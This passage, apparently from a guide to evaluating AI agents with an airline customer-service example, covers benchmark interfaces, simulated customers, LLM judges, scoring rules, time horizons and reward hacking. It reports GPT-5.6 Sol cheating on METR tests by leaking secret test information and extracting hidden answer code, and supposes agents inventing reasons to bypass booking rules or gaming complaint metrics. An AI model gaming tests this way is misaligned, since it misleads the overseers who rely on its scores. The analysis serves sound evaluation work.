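OSWorld gives an agent a desktop computer and a task such as editing a spreadsheet, then checks the final state of the machine. Epoch AI went through its 361 tasks and found that in nearly half, the agent can avoid much or all of the work with windows, menus and buttons that the benchmark appears to test. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. One task asks it to fill every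 blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a short script gives the same result and the same score.

These percentages depend on the judgement of two reviewers, and they may be too low. Li and colleagues ran OSWorld with an agent that could use the command line but couldn't see the screen. It solved most of the tasks, with about the same accuracy as a screen-reading agent using the same model, in half as many steps.

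According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), leading agents had scored above 85% on the corrected version of OSWorld by July 2026, while people scored 72% in the original study. Some of these agents may hardly have used the graphical interface, so their higher scores don't show that they handle it better than people do.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) states its test conditions clearly. Its agent scored 86.2 from screenshots alone, with a limit of 100 steps. It had no command-line tool, no special functions for the tasks, and no access to the structure of web pages or the text descriptions that software provides for screen readers. An agent under these conditions can still run code by opening a terminal window on the desktop and typing into it. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets although its harness had no code tool. Most of the rival scores in *Qwen-CUA* come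 from other organisations' reports, so the conditions behind them may differ.

To isolate the effect of the interface, *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks through two interfaces, keeping the goals, starting states and scoring the same. One group could only use the screen. The other had to use a library of ready-made commands for each application and couldn't edit the files directly. Through the screen, GPT-5.4 passed 59.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 55.9%. Through commands, each passed 24.3%, and the best agent, which used GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%.

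This result largely reflects faults in the library rather than the models' ability to use commands. The library could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the scorer checked. When Zhou and colleagues repaired it, the best score with commands rose to 69.3%. They knew what the scorer would check when they made the repairs, so they treat this figure as an upper bound, not a fair result. They also examined 80 failed runs by the same agent with the original library, and attributed 93.8% of them to missing or faulty commands.

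A free command line and a fixed set of commands are very different interfaces, though an evaluator could describe either as "code". Similarly, if the airline's agent has no tool for passing customers to a colleague, it can't hand over a difficult case, and the airline shouldn't count that as poor judgement.

### Who plays the customer

In τ-bench and its successor, a language model plays the customer, which is much cheaper than hiring people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the simulated customer affects the score by running the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent and changing only the model that played the customer.

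| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The agent appears 9 percentage points better when Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the customer than it does with another customer. Claude may be better at playing the role, or it may have seen the tasks in training. Seshadri and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

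They then had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had sorted these into six levels of difficulty by running each task five times with a simulated customer, and chose three tasks that succeeded in none of the five runs, three that succeeded in one, and so on. To compare people with the simulation, they calculated

calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulated customers|

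where the sum runs over the six levels and w is the share of the human conversations at each level. The average success rate was 45.2% with American participants. With simulated customers it was 50%, because of how the tasks were chosen. That looks close, but the calibration error was 15.1 points, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Tasks that had always failed in simulation succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while those that had succeeded 60% of the time did so only 39.0% of the time.

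Part of the improvement on the hardest tasks could be chance. A task with a true success rate of 13% fails five times in a row about half the time, so some tasks that failed every run would have some successes if rerun, even with the same simulated customer. Chance probably doesn't explain all of the rise to 30.8%, and it doesn't explain the differences between groups of people.

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulation's calibration error was also larger for AAVE speakers, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success was about 19 points, though one of those groups had only 22 participants. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all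 the Standard American English speakers they recruited were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so other differences between the groups could contribute to the gap. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

Simulated customers were more polite than people. They used phrases like "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked about twice as many questions. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the calibration error for some groups by telling the simulated customers to be less polite.

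The reasons for failure differed too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the failures with people, and the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might work on the agent's mistakes with tools and neglect its handling of confused or incomplete requests.

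The study used one fairly old agent and 18 retail tasks, so the sizes of these gaps may not apply to newer agents or to airlines. But an airline has particular reason to worry about polite simulated customers, because if they accept a refusal after one explanation, the test never shows whether the agent holds to the 24-hour rule when someone pleads for an exception. Careful grading can't fix this, since graders can agree perfectly about conversations that don't represent real ones. For this reason, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, treats the realism of the simulation as a separate condition for a valid test.

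### What to state and what to vary

A score should come with enough detail for someone else to rebuild the interface. The evaluator can then change one part at a time and see whether the result holds.

| Part | State | Vary | Sign of an interface artefact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent sees | The format of each observation | Give the same facts as text and as a picture | It fails in only one format |
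| How it acts | Every tool, and any forbidden route | Add a missing tool or close a shortcut | Failures cluster where a tool is missing |
| What it remembers | What survives each turn, and the length limit | Show it lost information again | It repeats work, or fails once the limit is reached |
| Whom it talks to | The model playing the customer, and its instructions | Use another model, then people | The score or the causes of failure change |

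Changes to the interface should not change the task. Converting a scanned policy to text leaves the task the same, but adding the note "this booking is too old to cancel" changes it, because the agent no longer has to work that out. The briefing changed the maze game in a similar way by explaining its rules.

An artefact can also show up in the runs. OpenAI became suspicious partly because Sol spent a long time on each action and made little progress. Agents restricted to the screen passed at most 1.8% of Li and colleagues' tasks, but the screenshots filled the models' context windows (the amount of material they can take in at once) before the tasks ended. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well the agents could click.

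Suppose the airline's agent handles 88% of short conversations correctly but only 60% of those too long to fit in its memory. The memory limit may be the cause, but longer conversations also tend to involve more stubborn customers. To test this, the airline can rerun the long conversations and show the agent the original booking record again near the end. If its success rate rises to 86%, the harness was losing information that the agent needed. If the rate stays near 60%, the airline should examine how the agent responds to customers who keep pleading.

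Testing every combination would take too many runs. The airline can start with the interface it plans to use and vary one part of it on a sample of requests. When it compares two agents, it should make the same change for both, since a change that helps one may hurt the other.

The sixth clause of the definition is:

> *The airline tests the agent through the interface it will use in service. With each score it reports the model, the harness, the format of the booking and policy, the tools, what the agent can remember and who played the customer. It says whether a comparison is between models in the same harness or between complete products. It repeats a sample of tests with one part of the interface changed and the task left the same, and checks the simulated customers against real people of different ages and dialects.*

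## Judging runs and reducing them to one number

After the tests, the airline needs a verdict on each trajectory, then a number that helps it decide whether to use the agent. For test runs, it can compare the database with a gold answer. Once the agent is in service, nobody writes a gold answer for each customer, so companies often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. People tend to treat verdicts from the two methods as interchangeable.

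### Four scorers, one set of runs

Im tested whether they are. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, 24 times each, which produced 2,160 runs. Four scorers graded every run:

- **Database comparison:** the benchmark's own check, which compares the final records and the required actions with the gold answer.
- **LLM judge:** GPT-4.1 mini, which read the messages and tool calls but had neither the gold answer nor the policy. It judged each run twice, and a split decision counted as a pass.
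- **LLM judge with policy:** the same judge, with the full policy added to its instructions.
- **Simple rule:** a check that uses no model and compares two facts, whether the task calls for a change to the database and whether a change occurred. The run passes if the answers match.

The judge without the policy gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of runs, but its verdict matched the database comparison on only 56.2%. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the database comparison, and failed only 17 of those that passed it.

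These counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of all runs. A judge that passed every run would have agreed with itself every time and with the database comparison 53.4% of the time. Reading the conversations therefore improved agreement with the database comparison by less than three percentage points.

Asking a judge twice shows how much its verdict varies by chance, but not whether the verdict is right. A judge that takes a polite ending as a sign of success will make the same mistake both times. In a simpler example from Caban, a program that checks answers about the capital of France by looking for the word "Paris" accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

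### Comparing the scorers with people

The database comparison can be wrong too, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any scorer's verdict. They answered the three questions described earlier, about the request, the policy and the data. Im then weighted the runs to estimate agreement across all 2,160.

| Scorer | Agrees on the request | Agrees on the policy | Agrees on the data |
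| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database comparison | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Always answering "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On the first question, the judge without the policy did hardly better than the baseline in the bottom row, a scorer that always outputs yes. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs and wrongly failed 1.8%. The database comparison made fewer and more balanced mistakes, wrongly passing 7.0% and wrongly failing 11.2%.

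A common way to allow for lucky agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the first question, based on the figures above, kappa is about 0.63 for the database comparison and about 0.05 for the judge.

No scorer beat the baseline on policy compliance, and people also found it hard to judge whether a run complied. The two annotators initially agreed on 65% of runs. They then decided together to count a run as compliant if its final state complied with the policy, and judged the runs again separately. Agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31. Both had read the same policy, so this much disagreement is partly due to the question itself. The airline could split it into smaller questions, such as whether the agent checked the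 customer's identity before reading out the booking.

### The forbidden changes

The cancellation that began this example is one of 11 labelled runs in which the agent changed the database when it should not have. Im also tried stronger judges, all with access to the complete conversation.

| Scorer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
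| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Database comparison | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, did better but still passed more than half of the forbidden changes. Giving it the policy fixed this, but it then failed 40 of the 55 runs that the annotators considered correct on every question. The policy made almost no difference to the weaker judges. An airline therefore can't assume that a better model or more information will make a judge more accurate, and has to test the exact combination it plans to use.

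Eleven runs are too few for the difference between 10 and 11 to be meaningful. A judge that misses half of all forbidden changes on average could easily pass anywhere from three to eight of these runs.

The rule's perfect result was also guaranteed, because the rule detects changes that the task didn't call for, and Im defined the group as runs where the agent made such a change and the annotators judged its decision about the data to be wrong. A fairer test is all 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about the data. The database comparison caught 40 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the rule caught 24. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent made a change that was needed, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. For example, the rule would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong one of a customer's two bookings.

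The rule also depends on knowing in advance whether a change is expected. Im suggests that a company could specify this for each type of request. That works for baggage questions, which should never alter a booking, but not for cancellations, which the policy permits only for some bookings. The airline would need a short program that reads the fare type and booking date and applies the 24-hour rule. This is easy to write for basic-economy tickets, and it would catch the forbidden cancellation in live use as well as in testing. It would still pass an agent that correctly refuses to cancel but never tells the customer.

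A judge is more useful for checking the messages, if the question is narrow. Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluation gives some support for this. Three language models and Caban independently recorded which measure of agreement between raters each paper reported, if any, and whether it suited the study. They agreed well on the first question (0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale that corrects for chance) and much less on the second (0.54). About one in ten of the quotations the models gave as evidence did not appear in the paper. The airline could ask its judge whether the agent told the customer that the booking was cancelled, require it to quote the sentence that shows this, and have a program check that the sentence appears in the messages.

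### Multiplying the errors

Mistakes in judging come on top of flawed tasks and unrealistic simulated customers. Caban proposes a model of how these problems combine:

overall validity ≤ task validity × simulation validity × judgement validity

Here each factor runs from 0 to 1, and validity means roughly how much of the score reflects what the test was meant to measure. A test that loses 30% of its validity at the first stage, 20% at the second and 25% at the third ends up with 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. More than half of the "valid signal" is lost, although no single stage loses more than 30%.

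Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem, and it assumes that the losses are independent. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 30 have a flawed task, 20 an unrealistic customer and 25 a wrong verdict. If these problems are independent, about 42 runs have none of them. If they overlap as much as possible, 70 runs have none, and if they never overlap, only 25 have none. So the product is not really an upper limit in this example. Overlap seems quite likely in practice, because an ambiguous request may confuse both the simulated customer and the judge.

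The factors are also hard to estimate. Caban puts task validity for τ-bench's retail tasks at 0.62, based on a 38% pass rate for an agent that does nothing, but that pass rate comes from the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent passed only 6% of the retail tasks, which would give a task validity of 0.94. Multiplying this by Caban's simulation figure of 0.88 for speakers of Standard American English gives 0.83 instead of 0.55, before any loss from judging.

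The third factor, judgement validity, has no measured value for any of the four benchmarks to which Caban applies the model. Caban measures it by agreement between raters, which can't be calculated for the three benchmarks scored by a single fixed program. The fourth, WebArena, relies partly on a language model for scoring, but nobody has published a comparison of its verdicts with people's. Caban therefore declines to calculate a total. Evidence like Im's comparison could fill this gap for τ²-bench.

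The model works best as a reminder to check every stage. An airline that reported "42% validity" would be claiming more precision than it has. It would learn more from a list of the runs that each problem affected, since errors that cancel out in the average score may matter a lot for one type of request.

### One success or every success

Even with perfect verdicts, the airline still has to turn them into a number. Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, and two measures describe this:

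- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each independent attempt at any task, a vendor could truthfully report either a pass@4 of 99.8% (the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, 1 − 0.2⁴) or a pass^4 of 41% (the chance that all four succeed, 0.8⁴).

These figures depend on both the average and how the failures are distributed. All three agents below succeed on 80% of their attempts. The last column shows a measure of consistency, explained later.

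| Agent | At least one of 4 | All 4 | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 99.8% | 41.0% | 0.36 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 60% of the time on the rest | 98.7% | 56.5% | 0.52 |
| Always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks, never on the rest | 80.0% | 80.0% | 1.00 |

The airline might well prefer the third agent. If the tasks it never completes have something in common, such as group bookings, the airline can send those to an employee and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do this with the first agent, because it can't tell which customers the agent will fail.

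Pass@k makes sense when someone can try several times and keep the attempt that worked. A programmer, for example, can generate four patches and use the one that passes a good set of tests. Pass@k is the wrong measure for the forbidden cancellation, since three correct refusals don't restore a booking the agent cancelled on the fourth attempt. Pass^k suits that case better, but the average is still useful. If each customer asks once, the average success rate, weighted by how common each request is, predicts how many customers get the right treatment.

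When there are only a few runs, raising the observed success rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the result more than an unlucky one lowers it. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task, this method gives 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41%, for pass^4. A better method is to calculate the fraction of all possible sets of four runs that contain only successes. Only one of the five sets does, so the estimate is 20%. This estimate is very imprecise for a single task, but the errors average out over many tasks.

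Repeated attempts at the same task also provide very little evidence about other tasks. An airline that runs one cancellation request 24 times learns a lot about how the agent handles that request, but very little about how it will handle the next customer's. Im therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole tasks instead of treating the 2,160 runs as independent.

### Whether newer agents are more reliable

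In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of the 165 research and file-handling tasks in GAIA and the 26 airline tasks in the cleaned version of τ-bench.

Their measure of consistency is

consistency = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

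where p is the share of runs on a task that succeed. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. The silent agent would get full marks, since consistency deliberately says nothing about whether the agent is any good. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds at random half the time will score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, because its share of successes varies by chance from one set of runs to the next. Low scores are therefore hard to tell apart.

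Rabanser and colleagues found that models had become much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. Across repeated runs, agents tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order, which can matter when an agent has to buy one ticket before cancelling another.

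Consistency is only one part of their account of reliability. They also measured:

- **robustness**, by breaking tools, changing data formats and rephrasing the instructions;
- **predictability**, by asking the agent how confident it was and comparing its answer with the result;
- **safety**, by checking how often the agent broke a constraint and how serious the violation was.

Most models coped well with the broken tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. This matters to an airline because customers word their cancellation requests in different ways. Newer models' overall stated confidence generally matched their success rate better, but on GAIA they had not improved at telling which particular answers were wrong.

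Rabanser and colleagues average the first three parts, including consistency, into an overall score but keep safety separate, because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may still be unacceptable if the remaining 1% is catastrophic. Their safety score has a milder version of the same problem. They multiply the violation rate by the average severity and subtract the result from 1, counting a serious violation as 1 and a minor one as 0.25. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4%. The airline should publish the raw number of serious violations.

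These results call for caution because the study used two benchmarks with one harness each, and a language model judged the safety violations. Im found that such judging can go badly wrong on customer-service conversations, although Rabanser and colleagues asked their judge to look for four specific kinds of violation, which is easier than deciding whether a whole run succeeded. They acknowledge that the weights in their overall score are a matter of choice. Upreti and colleagues avoid that choice by reporting a separate score for each ability, because combining the scores discards the information that would explain a failure.

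### Credit for part of a task

A scorer also has to decide how to mark a run that gets only some things right. In Im's human labels for 120 runs, the annotators answered yes for 68 runs on the request, 83 on the policy and 67 on the data, but only 55 runs got all three yeses. The runs score 60.6% if each yes earns a third of a mark and 45.8% if a run must get all three, a difference of about 15 points that comes only from the marking. Im selected the sample to include many disagreements between scorers, so neither figure is the agents' general success rate.

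The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the airline checks whether the agent looked up the booking, made the right decision, gave the true reason and left other records alone. Agent A passes three of these four checks on every run. Agent B passes all four on 60% of its runs and none on the rest.

| Agent | Partial credit | All or nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 75% | 0% |
| B | 60% | 60% |

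Partial credit is useful to a developer who wants to know how close an agent is to completing a task. Small errors add up over a long task, as in the Tower of Hanoi, so an all-or-nothing score can stay near zero for a long time while the agent improves. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this by giving credit for each completed level.

All-or-nothing scoring is safer for the airline's purchase. If the item agent A misses is always the decision, partial marks give it 75% for looking up every booking and then deciding wrongly. Correct preparation doesn't make up for cancelling a ticket against the rules. The airline can still use partial marks to diagnose failures, provided that a forbidden change sets the whole run's score to zero.

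Partial-credit scores are not comparable with all-or-nothing scores, even on identical tasks. If one vendor reports agent A's partial-credit score of 75% and another reports agent B's all-or-nothing score of 60%, agent A seems better, although it has never completed a request. A later version of a benchmark may change its scoring rule as well as its tasks, so readers need to check the rule before they attribute a change in score to the agents. If the individual marks are available, readers can recalculate both scores under the same rule.

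### Measuring success by the length of the task

A success rate means little without information about how hard the tasks were. METR's time horizon is meant to solve this by expressing an agent's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Because the horizon measures human time, an agent with a 10-hour horizon may finish a 10-hour task in 20 minutes. It may also use far more text than a person would ever write.

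The calculation has three steps. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It runs the agent about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a curve that predicts success from the human time and reads off where the curve crosses 50%. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

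Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the formula gives 50%), and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/s). For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the 80% horizon is 5 hours if s = 2, 2.5 hours if s = 1, and about 1 hour if s = 0.6. The two figures can therefore differ widely, which matters to a company that needs dependable work. Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for handling an airline's cancellations.

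METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fit is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. If an agent fails a few one-minute tasks for some odd reason, this flattens the whole curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one.

"80% success" also has more than one meaning, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out. It can mean that the agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, or that its success rate averages 80% over all tasks of that length. These can differ. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on four one-hour tasks and 10% of the time on a fifth, it exceeds 80% on the typical task, but its average is 78%.

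The measure also has a ceiling, because no task in METR's suite takes a person more than 30 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. A few lucky runs on those five could greatly change a strong model's horizon, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Any horizon above 30 hours is extrapolated from the curve, with no data at that length.

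METR's tasks are mostly in software and research, and the result doesn't carry over to other work. In a January post on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) says that horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Even on software and research tasks, the margin of error has typically been a factor of two in each direction, so METR considers it pointless to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

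### When one rule decides the result

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran into this ceiling in June 2026, and its evaluation also had a problem that more tasks would not have solved. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

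METR then had to decide how to count these runs.

| How the cheating runs count | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Every row uses the same runs, yet the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Depending on which figure is used, Sol either falls short of the 16 hours that Claude Mythos Preview reached in an earlier evaluation or is far ahead of every other model. The success rates behind these horizons may differ less. If s = 1, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours completes half of all 11.3-hour tasks, while one with a horizon of 270 hours completes 96% of them.

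METR states that it counts cheating as failure as its standard method, but a reader who sees only "11.3 hours" in a chart can't tell that this decision produced the number. The rule is sensible for measuring how much work the agent will do in the permitted way. It may underestimate what the agent can do, since an agent that found a shortcut might also have solved the task honestly.

Leaving out the cheating runs is neutral only if the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. Sol's cheating also left METR with no usable runs on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work for one person. Counting cheating as success measures how good the agent is at getting a high score, which would be useful to know for security but is weak evidence of its software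 skills.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, but based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

Closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks would settle the matter. An evaluator who can't do that should report every version of the score, as METR did. The airline could face the same problem if its agent invents a medical reason to get a cancellation past the booking system. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 20 use a trick like this. The score is 50% if tricks count as failures, 62.5% if the airline drops those runs, and 70% if they count as successes. The airline's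 definition already treats getting round a rule as failure, so it should report 50% as its main result and say how many runs used tricks. Why agents use tricks is a separate question, which depends on how developers train and reward them.

The seventh clause of the definition is:

> *A program checks the records after every run, and an LLM judge answers only specific questions about the messages. Two people who cannot see those verdicts label a sample of passed and failed runs, and the airline reports how often each scorer wrongly passes and wrongly fails. A run succeeds only if it meets every condition, and one forbidden change fails it. The airline repeats each request at least four times and reports both the average and the share of requests that succeed every time. Before testing, it decides how to count cheating, broken runs and partial successes, and it reports how many runs each decision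 affects.*

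## What optimisation does to a loose metric

A check that wrongly passes a few runs does limited harm while the airline only uses it to observe an agent. If 3 runs in 100 pass when they should fail, the score is three points too high. The same check can do far more damage once a developer trains agents on it, or tries fifty versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score, because training and selection favour whatever passes, including runs that should have failed.

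### Keeping whatever passes

Suppose that 5% of an agent's behaviours exploit the test and always pass, while the other 95% do the task honestly and pass half the time. The pass rate is 5% + 47.5% = 52.5%, but the agent actually succeeds at the task only 47.5% of the time. The developer keeps the behaviours that passed, produces a new agent that behaves in the same proportions as those, and does this for six rounds in total. The ratio of exploits to honest behaviours doubles each round, because every exploit passes but only half of the honest behaviours do.

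| Rounds of selection | Share of exploits | Pass rate | Real success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.0% | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 54.8% | 45.2% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 81.4% | 18.6% |
| 6 | 77.1% | 88.6% | 11.4% |

The pass rate rises from 52.5% to about 89% while real success falls from 47.5% to about 11%, so a developer who watches only the pass rate sees what looks like steady progress.

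The example leaves out that honest behaviours would probably improve too in real training. Exploits also spread faster when the task is harder. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, six rounds would raise the share of exploits from 5% to only 9%. If no honest attempt could pass, only exploits would survive the first round. A test that rejects correct work, as some in the coding benchmarks do, is therefore more dangerous in training than in a benchmark.

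None of this requires an agent that understands the test or intends to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes image models that learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more cases. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### Goodhart's law

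In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the airline tests many agents whose true success rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and luck in the test adds noise of the same size. If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of an agent's true rate is

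average + (score − average) × variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of noise)

An agent that scores 82% is 12 points above average, but its true rate is probably about 70 + 12 × ½ = 76%. The airline should still prefer it to an agent that scores 78%, but will be disappointed if it expects 82%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds only in the range where it was observed. Among ordinary agents, those that quote more of the fare policy may well refuse correctly more often. But an agent trained to quote as much as possible will paste the whole policy into every reply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

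Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the metric and the goal. Agents that look up bookings more often may also make better decisions, because careful agents do both. If the developer orders every agent to look up each booking three times, the agents will do more look-ups without making better decisions.

In adversarial Goodhart, someone whose goals differ from those of the metric's designer exploits the metric. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Similarly, if an airline rewards its agent for each resolved complaint, the agent might open complaints so that it can close them.

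These mechanisms often occur together but need different remedies. More test runs reduce noise, but if an agent is cheating, they only make the estimate of its inflated pass rate more precise.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward or test score in a way that doesn't serve the purpose of that measure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked under what conditions a proxy reward would make this impossible.

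Their definition compares policies, which here are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. J₁(π) is the true reward that policy π can expect, and J₂(π) is the reward it can expect from the proxy. The proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies the wrong way round. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing the agent's proxy reward can never reduce its true reward.

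In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward to a clean attic than to a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot makes a definite choice about each room. It gives no reward for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

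That changes if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 60% of the time, earns an average of 0.6 points from both the proxy and the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, earns 0.5 from the proxy and 1.5 from the owner, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot even though it is better for the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When the set of policies includes all those that can act at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same reward. Neither is a useful simplification of the true reward. The same holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and for the set of nearly deterministic ones. But if the set is finite and its policies don't all behave alike, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Language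 models sample their words from probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts, so the first result seems closer to their situation.

The result is limited to environments with a finite number of states and actions, and to rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The definition is also very strict, because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never find the policies it misranks. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot whose proxy overlooks the value of solving climate change. The robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so the oversight does no harm. A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily be hacked in practice, and they leave it to experiments to show how often hacking occurs and how bad it is.

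*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of reward hacking that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. The definition starts with a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

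By this definition, the selection example counts as reward hacking from the first round, when real success falls below 47.5%. But suppose training also raised the success rate of honest attempts from 50% to 90%, while exploits grew to 20% of behaviour. Real success would be 0.8 × 90% = 72%. This would not count as reward hacking, although the agent would cheat in one run in five and an airline would want to know about those runs.

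### How far a developer can push a learned proxy

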